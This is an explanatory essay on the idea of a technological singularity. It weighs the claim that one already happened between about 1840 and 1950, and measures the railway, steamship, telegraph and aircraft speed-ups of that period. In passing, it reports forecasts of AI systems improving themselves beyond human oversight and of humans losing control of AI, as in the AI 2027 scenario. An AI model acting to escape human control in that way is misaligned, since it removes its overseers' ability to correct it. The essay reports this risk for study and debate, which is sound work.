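# Past technological transitions described as singularities, and what they show about AI

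## What a technological singularity is

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier expectations stop applying. Most people who use the term expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause one in the future. A few writers think the singularity already happened, between roughly 1840 and 1950, when railways, steamships, telegraphs, aircraft and mechanised war transformed the world. If they are right, another one seems more plausible. But the same history can also support the argument that people will adapt to AI as they did to steam and electricity.

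The term "technological singularity" has never had a fixed meaning, which makes arguments about it hard to settle. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings from the literature and notes that some critics want to drop the term altogether.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, the function 1/x has a singularity at zero, where it has no value and near which its values grow without limit. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer, was apparently the first to apply the word to the history of technology. His remark is known secondhand from *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial essay by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology appeared to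 be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people knew. The remark does not concern intelligent machines.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century.

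Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's term. In a 1983 magazine piece, reprinted in part in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no observer can see into. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both men and set out four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He noted that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only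 "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and again broadened its meaning. Danaylov quotes his definition of the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) write that Kurzweil dates this period to the mid-2040s and identifies it with a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. They also trace the idea to the historian Henry Adams, well before von Neumann.

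### Four senses

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out there that the word "singularity" covered at least three claims: that technological development becomes extremely fast (*verticality*), that someone creates a mind greater than the human one (*superintelligence*), and that beyond some date people can foresee almost nothing (*unpredictability*). Vinge appeared to believe all three. Bostrom asked what we should say if the first two came true but the aftermath turned out to be foreseeable. We could say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had misjudged its nature. Bostrom thought the choice was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would stop talking past each other.

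He chose that example because he doubted unpredictability in particular. He argued that, barring a serious mistake, a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and great power to make the world fit them. Anyone who could guess who the makers would be and what they wanted could therefore guess a good deal about the result. And if the result were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to steer events, because nobody could estimate the consequences of any present action. Vinge replied that his intuition was still that a superhuman world would be hard to know. But he conceded that he had come to find a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible, and he called verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

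Bostrom's list suits a debate about AI better than it suits history, because superintelligence is a particular invention that nobody had in 1950. Superintelligence mattered to Good because it would close a feedback loop, and other inventions might do the same, so we can broaden that sense to include any such loop. We can also add the claim about human affairs in von Neumann's remark, which the list leaves out. This gives four senses.

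A process has feedback when its output speeds up the process itself, as when machines design better machines. It becomes *runaway feedback* only if the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, arguing that each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers an average of 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total, including itself, before the process dies out. At 1.1, the process keeps growing until something outside it stops it. Many technologies help people make other technologies, so whether any of them causes a runaway depends on how strong that help is.

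A *prediction horizon* is a date beyond which people cannot usefully foresee what will happen. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to run into it. They had once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, he said, but now found an "opaque wall" across the near future. In the mild version of the idea, which Vinge defended in 1998, progress after the horizon is only harder to understand than past progress was. In the strong version, nothing after the horizon can be known, though few people seem to hold this view when pressed.

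A *break in growth* is a sharp increase in the growth rate of some measured quantity. Identifying one requires naming the quantity, which people who talk about "progress" often don't do. Hanson asked Vinge which measure of progress he had in mind, and whether the growth rate of world product (the total output of the world's economies) would work.

The last sense, a *rupture in human life*, is a change in how people live, work, govern and fight that is so great that the old ways cannot continue. This sense is the closest to von Neumann's words and to Kurzweil's definition, and the hardest to measure.

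These senses do not have to occur together. Sandberg gives a case without acceleration, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. Nobody notices much for a long time, and then machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range and keeps rising. Life might change beyond recognition, even though machine intelligence never grew faster than its steady trend. In other cases the senses contradict each other. Kurzweil extends smooth trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending that trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the strong prediction horizon, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, since faster minds would outpace the old trend.

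### Three shapes of growth

Much of the argument about breaks and runaways is about the shape of a curve. In the formulas below, y is the size of a quantity that starts at 1, and dy/dt is the amount it gains per year.

*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate. At 2% a year the formula is dy/dt = 0.02y. The quantity doubles about every 35 years, however large it has become, and after 50 years it is 2.7 times its original size.

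*Hyperbolic growth* is growth whose percentage rate rises with size. Squaring the y produces it: dy/dt = 0.02y². The quantity still begins growing at 2% a year, but the rate is 4% once it has doubled and 16% once it has reached eight times its original size. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 50 years. Equivalently, 1/y falls by exactly 0.02 every year, from 1 at the start to zero at year 50, so y grows without limit as year 50 approaches.

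An *S-curve* starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg writes it as growth proportional to both the current level, y, and the distance from y to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10 and initial growth close to 2% a year, the equation is dy/dt = 0.002y(10 − y).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.55 |
| 37.5 | 2.12 | 4 | 1.90 |
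| 43.75 | 2.40 | 8 | 2.10 |
| 50 | 2.72 | diverges | 2.32 |
| 200 | 54.6 | – | 8.58 |

For the first 50 years, the exponential and the S-curve are so close that they might be hard to tell apart in noisy real data. The S-curve grows by more each year until about year 110, when it begins to flatten. Someone living through its early stretch could hardly tell from the curve alone that it has a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. As Fisher and Severini explain, he claims that each technology builds on its predecessors, so that a series of ever steeper S-curves adds up to exponential growth overall.

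Sandberg also shows that a small change in an exponent separates exponential from hyperbolic growth. In the equation dy/dt = gyᵠ, growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1, but y reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is even slightly above 1. With g at 0.02 and y starting at 1, this takes 50 years if φ is 2 and 500 years if φ is 1.1. Some economists have rejected such equations because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg's reply, which seems right, is that a formula can describe growth well for a long time and then fail before its infinite date. The date is then a sign that the regime has to change by about that time. Vinge never expected infinities either. Explaining his choice of word in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there need become infinite.

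An exponential curve, by contrast, has no special date. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, observed that exponential growth on an ordinary chart appears to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked steep now looks flat, and the curve looks steep at the new edge. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was due then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that his metaphor referred to the event horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and never to a point of infinity. That fairly describes a prediction horizon, but Kelly was objecting to the idea of a break in growth, and his objection still stands. It also bears on a July 2026 statement by Sam Altman, the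 head of the AI company OpenAI, that the singularity was under way. Altman described it as part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point. If the curve is exponential, its steepness cannot be the reason for picking 2026, so the reason must come from one of the other senses of "singularity".

### Whether a past event can qualify

By Vinge's definition, the changes of 1840–1950 were not a singularity because they produced no superhuman intellect. When he compared his singularity with earlier upheavals in 2005, he listed the printing press, agriculture and fire, and thought the closest analogy was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, a much larger change than the telegraph. Yet he accepted in 1998 that others could reasonably use the word for other kinds of technical progress, as von Neumann had. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, recalled a man in the audience at a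 1982 AI conference who thought one version had already happened centuries ago, a gentle one in which people and their machines gradually form a larger whole. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was on Hanson's list of invitees, later argued that the singularity happened in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

A definition can also be too broad, since a useful one has to exclude most periods. If fast change by the standards of one's grandparents is enough, then every generation since the first factories has lived through a singularity, and we learn nothing about any of them by using the word.

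Each sense of "singularity" raises questions about the years from 1840 to 1950 that evidence can answer. Did railways and telegraphs speed up invention, and by enough to set off a runaway process? How much of the world of 1950, including its wars, did careful observers foresee, and how far ahead? Did the technologies, or the economies that used them, depart suddenly from their earlier trends, and if so, when? Did people who lived through the period find that they could not continue their old ways of life, and did they feel this more than people in other centuries? Because locomotives helped engineers meet sooner but could not design new locomotives, it is a further question how far the answers apply to AI.

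## The claim that the singularity has already happened

Later writers who make this claim often start from *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010), a blog post of under 300 words. Shalizi wrote that the singularity has happened, that it was over by the end of 1918, and that we call it the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", which is historians' name for the years from the French Revolution to the First World War. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion". He listed six things that people expect of a future singularity and answered each with "Check", but gave almost no evidence.

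### Shalizi's six items

The first item on the list is technology that grows exponentially, yet so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it far. Both can be true if a total, such as economic output, grows at a steady rate that is easy to extrapolate, while the technologies behind it are hard to predict. Someone in 1840 could have expected far more machinery by 1918 and still had no idea of radio. On this reading, the item describes a mild prediction horizon but does not establish a break in growth, because an exponential curve has the same growth rate at every date.

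The next element is a disorienting transformation of human life, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation. Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2010) reprinted the post on the group blog Making Light as *Awaiting the owl*, where a reader measured this change by infant mortality among white New Englanders. About 200 of every 1,000 babies died in infancy in 1850, 20 to 30 in 1950, and about 10 in 2000, so roughly nine-tenths of the fall came before 1950. The reader argued that many customs and religious and economic arrangements had made sense only while parents expected to lose children.

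The most familiar item is the end of the age-old limits of space and time. Another of Nielsen Hayden's readers linked it to railways, which brought standard time, and to the telegraph, which let messages travel faster than messengers. Shalizi's word "annihilation" is an exaggeration, but we can at least measure the change in speed.

The "embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines" is harder to interpret. If it means the literal merger that Kurzweil predicts, it had not happened by 1918. It makes more sense as a claim about habits and attitudes, because people had come to work at the pace of machines and some admired this.

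The last two items are the most original. Shalizi says that the period created vast, inhuman systems of "information-processing, communication and control", namely the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy, both public and private. He says these systems treat people as disposable, including the people who staff them, and have an implacable drive to absorb more of the world. He chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human for systems that calculate ceaselessly but "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". For example, a large company can set prices, hire and expand for decades while every person in it is replaceable and no single employee knows everything that its decisions depend on.

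He does not explain the end date. Several of Nielsen Hayden's readers offered the First World War as the turning point. One argued that a belief in unlimited progress under European supremacy had dominated Western thought before 1914 and no longer could after 1918. The science-fiction novelist Charlie Stross observed that the war left almost no hereditary dictatorships standing. A reader who specialised in East Asia answered that monarchy had been declining for centuries, and that the Great Depression mattered more in that region than the war did. These arguments are all about when a political order ended, and none shows that technical change stopped, or even slowed, in 1918.

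### Other dates and other evidence

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson put the steepest change at about the same time as Shalizi did, but much of his evidence comes from after 1918. In an editorial for the magazine *Postscripts*, Bisson described an S-curve that began 500 years ago with print and the European discovery of the Americas. It steepened slowly until the 1850s, rose sharply around 1900, and has since flattened.

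He tells the story through his mother's life. She grew up in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city. The family went there once a year, by overnight steamboat, when the tobacco crop was sold. Entertainment was sheet music on the parlour piano. She knew the tenor Enrico Caruso only from newspapers that came by boat once a week, until a record arrived and she heard him sing. The telephone followed while she was still a girl, then electric light and Roosevelt's voice on the radio. Her Uncle Jim bought a Ford, which put the city of Evansville an hour away. Later she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding, and two weeks before she died her daughter telephoned her from Thailand.

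Bisson's test is whether a person dies in the world they were born into. He says his mother did not, but he and his readers will. This applies the rupture sense of "singularity" to a single lifetime, and his best detail is that Evansville is still an hour away. But a novelist's account of one life, told to make a point, cannot show how typical that life was. He also makes the idea of fusion with machines somewhat more concrete by describing Caruso's recorded voice as something people have off-loaded into a shared memory.

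*The Telegraph Was America's First Singularity*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, covers the United States from 1815 to 1845. It defines a singularity as the point on a curve past which a fixed viewer cannot see, like the point where the wall of a round building curves out of view from the street. This definition describes a prediction horizon, but most of the essay's evidence concerns the volume of information and the political turmoil that came with it. The circulation of New York's daily papers rose from 18,200 in 1832 to about 60,000 in 1836. Abolitionists used steam presses and the post to send their literature south, and in 1835 a mob in Charleston burned it. On 24 May 1844, Samuel Morse sent a message from Washington to Baltimore in about a second, and according to the essay, the world was immediately and profoundly different.

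The dates are a problem for this account because cheap newspapers, postal campaigns and mobs all came before Morse's line, which opened a year before the period ends. The essay partly concedes this by saying that in 1843 "the real singularity was still ahead". Its evidence better supports a long communications boom driven by the post and the steam press than one caused by the telegraph.

The political argument does not depend on the telegraph coming first. Some newspapers wanted the federal government to own the new network. Reason argues that government ownership would have let slaveholders and their allies censor telegrams as they had censored the mail, and that Congress rejected it only because it saw no profit in the business. For AI, the essay concludes that Americans have survived one singularity and grew powerful afterwards, but that choices made during such a period are unusually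 hard to undo. The same generation expanded slavery westwards and went to war with Mexico, and the essay traces the consequences to the Civil War.

The economic historian Brad DeLong describes the longest transition, in two stages. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he writes that 1750–1870 opened up the possibilities and 1870–2010 set the patterns into which the human world will probably grow. When he reposted the text, he added an introduction that dates "the real singularity" to 1776–1914, so even one author's dates can differ by decades.

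DeLong gives three criteria, which are more definite than his dates. The first is that few people in the richest places now farm, weave, dig or shape things by hand, as most people always had. The second is that those places have enough food, shelter and clothing for everyone. The third is the role of the economy in history. He argues that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the start, so a historian needed perhaps 500 years to see it change. After about 1750, economic change was fast enough to drive the history of a single century. He adds that the transformation is only half made. When he wrote, he estimated that at least a quarter of people still lived much like their pre-industrial ancestors, and only a tenth lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year.

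| Source | Dates | What makes it a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Shalizi | The long nineteenth century, over by 1918 | Six features that people expect of a future singularity |
| Bisson | Steepening from the 1850s, steepest from about 1900, now flattening | A person could not recognise the world of their childhood |
| Reason | 1815–1845, in the United States | Cheap, fast communication and an unforeseeable future |
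| DeLong | 1750–1870 and 1870–2010; elsewhere 1776–1914 | New kinds of work, the end of necessity, and an economy that drives history |

None of these writers dates the transition to 1840–1950. The closest match is the comment about infant mortality between 1850 and 1950, which concerns one statistic. Academic writers have also considered more than one singularity. Grinin's *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* lists a 2011 paper by Magee and Devezas, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, among the discussions of Kurzweil's forecast. The range 1840–1950 is therefore a convenience, useful because it includes the broadcasting, motoring and flying that fill Bisson's story, most of which an end date of 1918 would exclude.

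### Objections to the claim

The most common objection to Shalizi's claim is that it leaves out superintelligence. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, a 2016 paper, defines a singularity as acceleration plus discontinuity plus superintelligence, a definition distilled from nearly a decade of research on the subject. The nineteenth century has at best two of the three. Stross made the same point in the comments on Nielsen Hayden's post, citing Vinge's original definition. The critic Russell Letson added that even farming and writing did not change the fundamentals of human nature, whereas a superhuman mind might hold values that we could not grasp at all.

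One reader replied that the term is not worth defending because Vinge's singularity is never going to happen, but that assumes what is in dispute. Another reader gave a better answer by developing Shalizi's own items on markets and bureaucracies. This reader argued that a president rarely overrides the bureaucracy because it handles some problems far better than any one person could, and that political leaders who override markets usually make things worse. On this view, both systems are a kind of narrow AI, superhuman within a limited field, and can get into feedback loops that wreck an economy.

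This answer partly meets the objection by identifying something that outperforms individuals, but it lacks Good's mechanism, in which the superior mind designs its own successor. People, rather than markets, write new company law, and people in or above a ministry decide how to reorganise it. A bureaucracy is also made of human minds, so its members can usually work out what it is doing, even when they cannot stop it.

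The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, made a different criticism in its reply to Shalizi's post. It called the post beautifully put, but argued that a singularity cannot be the one its believers hope for if it can happen without our noticing, or if people can debate whether it happened. It concluded that "the unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all", using the theological term for the end of the world.

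This is a fair remark about believers' hopes, but it is too strict as a test of whether a singularity has happened, because open debate doesn't rule one out. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes this statement before asking whether AI has really crossed that threshold. Whether AI has begun to improve itself depends on what the AI is doing, and people can disagree about that while it happens.

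People in the nineteenth century also saw that something enormous was under way, though they did not yet call it a singularity. Nielsen Hayden quotes Nietzsche, who called the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph premises whose "thousand-year conclusion no one has yet dared to draw". In Bisson's story, his elderly mother sits up in a car on a neon-lit bypass around her home town and asks what happened there.

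Other readers agreed that a singularity had already happened but thought there had been more than one. They proposed Gutenberg, Sumer, speech, fire, money and seafaring. A reader named Evan preferred the physicist's term "phase change", because water heated from well below freezing to well above boiling goes through two of them and obeys new rules after each. He suspected that the industrial revolution looks bigger than the others only because it is closer to us. Alter S. Reiss suggested comparing transitions by imagining a person moved from one period to the next. Someone from the Middle Palaeolithic who arrived in the Upper Palaeolithic would find dogs and spear-throwers, but people would still live in small bands of hunter-gatherers. Someone who went from the Mesolithic to the pottery-making Neolithic would find farms, cities, priests, armies and beer.

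Farming may well have been the larger change by Reiss's test. The case for treating industrialization as special rests on its speed. Farming took millennia, but industrialization took a century or two, so Bisson's mother could live through much of it. The objection succeeds against the claim that the industrial revolution was *the* singularity, but it does not show that the industrial revolution wasn't one. It also makes the word less informative, because if seafaring and money count as singularities, we learn little about any particular century by calling it one.

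Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues instead that history contains no true singularities, only phase transitions, by which he means rapid shifts that societies could still govern. He lists seven events that came closest, from the invention of writing to the internet. The Industrial Revolution let growth exceed its old limits, he says, but it came in waves, and politics and resources constrained it. Nuclear weapons put civilisation at risk, but ordinary life went on under deterrence and treaties. In each case, societies eventually adapted through new norms and institutions.

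The word "eventually" makes this standard very hard to fail, because any society that survives to write the history has absorbed the shock in some way. The result also depends on whose institutions we consider. Makrehchi's list includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492, which he says evolving states and markets absorbed. But the Aztec and Inca states were destroyed, and most of the people of the Americas died. For them, human affairs as they had known them could not continue, which is what von Neumann's remark describes.

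Makrehchi also proposes five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern: whether simple models still forecast its performance, whether systems materially improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits and similar checks still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether society adapts within years or is overwhelmed within months. The last test shows how differently he uses the word "singularity" from DeLong or Bisson. The industrial transition strained countries' schools, courts and labour markets for generations but did not overwhelm them within months, and the test does not account for a change that is both slow and total. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be predictable, but he still sees "singularity-class tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes of extreme severity, and does not conclude that AI is safe just because earlier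 technologies were governable.

### Whether the AI version is a mirage

Shalizi ends his post by asking why science fiction keeps placing "a pale mirage" of the singularity in our future when the real one is so plainly in our past. He answers with Hegel's line that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, which means that people understand an age only as it ends. On this account, people who think they foresee a singularity are partly remembering one that has already happened.

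The post does not show that AI won't lead to a singularity. It suggests why the story appeals to people, but a story can have a suspicious origin and still be true. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on facts about machines and research, and the steam age has no bearing on whether those facts hold.

If anything, a past singularity makes a future one easier to believe in. Andrew Plotkin, who counted six transformations from language to computers, told his fellow readers on Nielsen Hayden's blog to watch for the next. Fabius Maximus' *The next singularity will change everything* (2019) likewise describes singularities in the distant past, one that has just ended, and another ahead. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* says more cautiously that if the industrial revolution was one of Hanson's growth modes, we might at some point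 enter another, possibly much faster one.

The mirage conclusion requires an extra premise, that the process has exhausted itself. The economist J. W. Mason supplies this premise in *The Singularity Is Over*. He endorses Shalizi's list almost word for word (he would replace "self-regulating market system" with "capital") and adds that technological innovation was slower in the past half-century than in any other fifty-year period since the end of the eighteenth century. He says this holds by any reasonable metric, but does not name one. A commenter pointed out that much of the world, China above all, was still industrialising at high speed.

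Bisson argues for the same premise by tracing newer machines back to older ones. The Saturn V rocket was already in the Wright brothers' aeroplane, he writes, and the iPod in the wind-up gramophone. But with hindsight anyone can do this for any invention. The telephone was in the telegraph, and the car in the steam carriage, yet Bisson counts the telephone and the car as part of the great change. His other reason is that computers will never tell us anything we have not told them to. AI systems that produce new mathematics have since disproved this.

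Assuming an S-curve does not determine when change begins to level off. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted one to milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology, and placed the peak rate of change about a century later than Bisson did. Modis (2012) calculated that if change were exponential, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the entire twentieth century. If it followed an S-curve, the baby-boom generation would see more change than anyone before or after. He kept the S-curve view in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), where he suggested that the next milestone after the peak, due around 2033, might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields.

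### From bureaucracies to language models

Shalizi no longer thinks the singularity is finished. The political scientist Henry Farrell made the change explicit in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in the newsletter Programmable Mutter in 2025. He proposed dropping the 1918 end date and treating mechanised work, electrification, computers and AI as successive rounds of one long transformation, a "Slow Singularity". In *AI as Social Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) wrote that the singularity "began two centuries ago" and that AI is best understood as another stage of it. On this view, AI is part of the real singularity, which has little in common with the one Vinge imagined.

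Farrell contrasts this with two better-known positions. The AI 2027 forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes companies using AI to speed up AI research until, within a few years, humans lose control of the systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect bottlenecks to slow the adoption of AI, as they slowed the adoption of electricity. Farrell agrees that adoption is slow but attributes this to politics, because putting a technology to use means reorganising work and institutions, and people fight over who gains.

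The underlying idea is Shalizi's point about inhuman information processors, which he applied to AI in the journal *Science* with Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) begins with the price system. A price compresses a great deal of detail about how people make and use a good into one number, which buyers and sellers can act on without knowing the detail. Government statistics similarly summarize a population, and elections summarize opinions. These summaries are lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the original detail from them, and the losses can do damage. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and so missed the instability that led to the 2008 crisis.

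They argue that a large language model is a summary of this kind, made from human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. People tend to treat the chatbot as a person, just as they speak of what "the market" wants. In a 2025 note on the paper, Shalizi wrote more bluntly that language models are more a new form of information retrieval than minds.

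Farrell and colleagues say that AI's potential impact looks larger, not smaller, when it is seen as a cultural technology, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They also say that the effects of such technologies differ markedly from those of steam or electricity. If they are right, the spread of government offices and the price system is a better model for AI than the railway.

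Their case is weakest where it denies that AI systems are agents. They describe an agent as something that perceives a changing world, acts on it, revises its understanding of it and forms new goals. They accept that an artificial system could in principle do all this, but in March 2025 they judged every existing system to be very far from it and said that enlarging the models would not change that. AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks have since come somewhat closer. A system can also be both a summary of what people have written and an agent that acts on it. Markets and bureaucracies have always needed people to act and, above all, to redesign them, so they are a poor guide to a technology that could do that work itself.

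## How travel and messages sped up between 1840 and 1950

The end of the old limits of space and time is the easiest to measure of the six items on Shalizi's list. Before steam, people, goods and news moved at the pace of a horse or a sailing ship, and that pace had hardly changed since antiquity. In *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark (2006) estimates the speed of Roman news from legal documents in Egypt, which scribes dated by the reigning emperor. When an emperor died, they kept using his name until word arrived from Italy, which took 56 days on average, or about one mile per hour in a straight line. News reached Venice from Lisbon, Damascus and Alexandria at almost the same speed around 1500. In 1798, the London *Times* reported Nelson's victory at the Battle of the Nile 62 days after it happened, or at 1.4 miles per hour.

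Good organisation could make news travel faster on land. The blog Slightly Intrepid (2023) gives two English examples. Word of Edward I's death in 1307 travelled from near the Scottish border to London at about 75 miles a day, and in 1482 a relay of ten riders brought news south from Berwick at 170 miles a day. Once riders changed horses along the way, there was little left to improve. The Pony Express used the same method to carry mail across the American West in 1860 and averaged about 190 miles a day.

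### Railways and standard time

Mail coaches took about 45 hours between London and Edinburgh in the 1830s. By 1862 an express train took ten and a half hours, and in 1937 the fastest took six. A horse can gallop at 30 miles per hour for only a few minutes, but a steam engine keeps going as long as it has coal and water. Smooth track mattered as much as steam, because a cart wheel sinks into the road and wastes energy deforming it, while an iron wheel barely dents an iron rail. A locomotive could therefore pull a long train of carriages at speeds that would have wrecked any coach on a road.

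Trains cannot steer around each other, so railway companies had to plan which train would occupy each stretch of line, and when. That required a standard time, which Britain did not have. Each town set its clocks by the sun, and because noon comes four minutes later for each degree of longitude further west, noon in Bristol was about ten minutes after noon in London. The difference hardly mattered to coach passengers, but it could make a rail passenger miss a connection, or put two drivers working from different clocks on the same track at once.

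Private railway companies in Britain and the United States standardized time, even for people who never took a train, more than thirty years before the law did. The Great Western Railway, which ran from London to Bristol, put its stations on London time in 1840, and most other British railways had done the same by the end of the decade. Parliament did not make Greenwich time the legal time until 1880. American railways kept dozens of different times until 18 November 1883, when they switched together to a few zones, each an hour apart. Congress made the zones law in 1918.

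Railways arrived in different countries at very different times. Clark counts 9,000 miles of line in the United States in 1850 and 6,100 in Britain, but only 300 in Russia and almost none in India. By 1910 the American network had grown to 352,000 miles, and India, with 33,000, had far more than Britain. A farmer in Bengal and a mill owner in Manchester would therefore have given dates decades apart for the end of the old limits on travel.

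### Steamships

Sailing ships depended on the wind, so passengers could not know when they would arrive. Rare Newspapers' *More on the time lag in news reporting…* collects Atlantic crossing times from travellers' diaries. Abigail Adams sailed from America to England in 30 days in 1784, while Benjamin Franklin took 67 days to sail from England to Philadelphia in 1726.

By the 1830s steamships were faster and more reliable than sailing ships, but they had to carry so much coal that they had little room for anything else. Clark cites the *Hugh Lindsay*, which left Bombay for Aden in 1830 with coal in its hold and cabins and on its decks, and barely enough space for the crew and the mail. In the 1840s the liner *Britannia* needed 640 tons of coal to carry 225 tons of cargo across the Atlantic. Shipowners used steam only for mail and other urgent or perishable freight.

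Four inventions improved steamships in the 1850s and 1860s. Screw propellers pushed against the water more effectively than paddle wheels. Iron hulls weighed 30–40% less than wooden ones. Compound engines, which use the same steam more than once, got more work from each ton of coal. Surface condensers turned used steam back into fresh water, so engineers no longer had to fill boilers with corrosive seawater. In the 1830s an engine burned ten pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, but by 1881 it needed only two. Carrying less coal also left room for more cargo.

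Steamships' speed rose more slowly than their efficiency. The *Great Western* could reach 10 miles per hour in 1838, and the *Mauretania* could reach 29 in 1907. On some routes, canals did more than better ships to shorten the trip. The Suez Canal, opened in 1869, cut the distance from London to Bombay by 41%.

Steam accounts for only part of the fall in shipping prices. In 1793 the East India Company charged £31 a ton to carry cotton goods from Bombay to London. By the 1840s, when sailing ships still carried nearly all cargo, the price from Calcutta had fallen to £3.60. In 1907 the trip from Liverpool to Bombay cost about £1.

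Ordinary service could also be much slower than the records suggest. In the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Accelerating Acceleration*, the inventor Buckminster Fuller recalls that at the start of the twentieth century his father, a leather importer in Boston, waited two months for mail to reach Buenos Aires and three months for it to reach India. The fast mail steamers of the time could have delivered it much sooner, so either Fuller remembered the waits as longer than they were or his father's letters went by slow freighter.

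### Cars and aircraft

Trains ran only between stations, and horses still did most of the hauling at either end. Cars were no faster than express trains, but they could go wherever there was a passable road, at any hour. That is why a Ford mattered so much to Bisson's family, who had previously visited the nearest city once a year.

Aircraft broke the Atlantic speed record abruptly because early ones could not fly far enough to cross, according to Katja Grace (2020) of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at up to 30 miles per hour, about the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But its flights covered hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. Designers spent the next sixteen years improving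 both range and speed, and their gains in speed appeared in the Atlantic record all at once when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber in 1919. They took about 16 hours and averaged roughly four times the speed of the record-holding liner.

Airlines did not begin regular transatlantic passenger services by aeroplane until 1939, and the first jet airliner entered service in 1952, two years after the period ends.

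### Messages that outran travellers

Before the electric telegraph, almost every message travelled only as fast as the person carrying it. The main exception was the optical telegraph, a chain of towers whose operators copied visual signals from one to the next. It worked only when the operators could see each other. Reason describes one between New York and Philadelphia that a group of businessmen ran for their own use from 1840. An electric telegraph replaces the towers with a wire. Pressing a key closes a circuit, and the current activates an electromagnet at the far end almost at once, in any weather.

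On 1 May 1844, the Whig Party chose Henry Clay as its presidential candidate in Baltimore. Morse's telegraph line from Washington was still unfinished, so a train carried the news to a railway junction between the two cities, where his partner Alfred Vail telegraphed it to Washington. It was the first American news sent by telegraph, and it arrived 75 minutes before the usual methods could bring it.

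Clark measured the effect over longer distances by comparing the dates of distant events with the dates on which the *Times* reported them.

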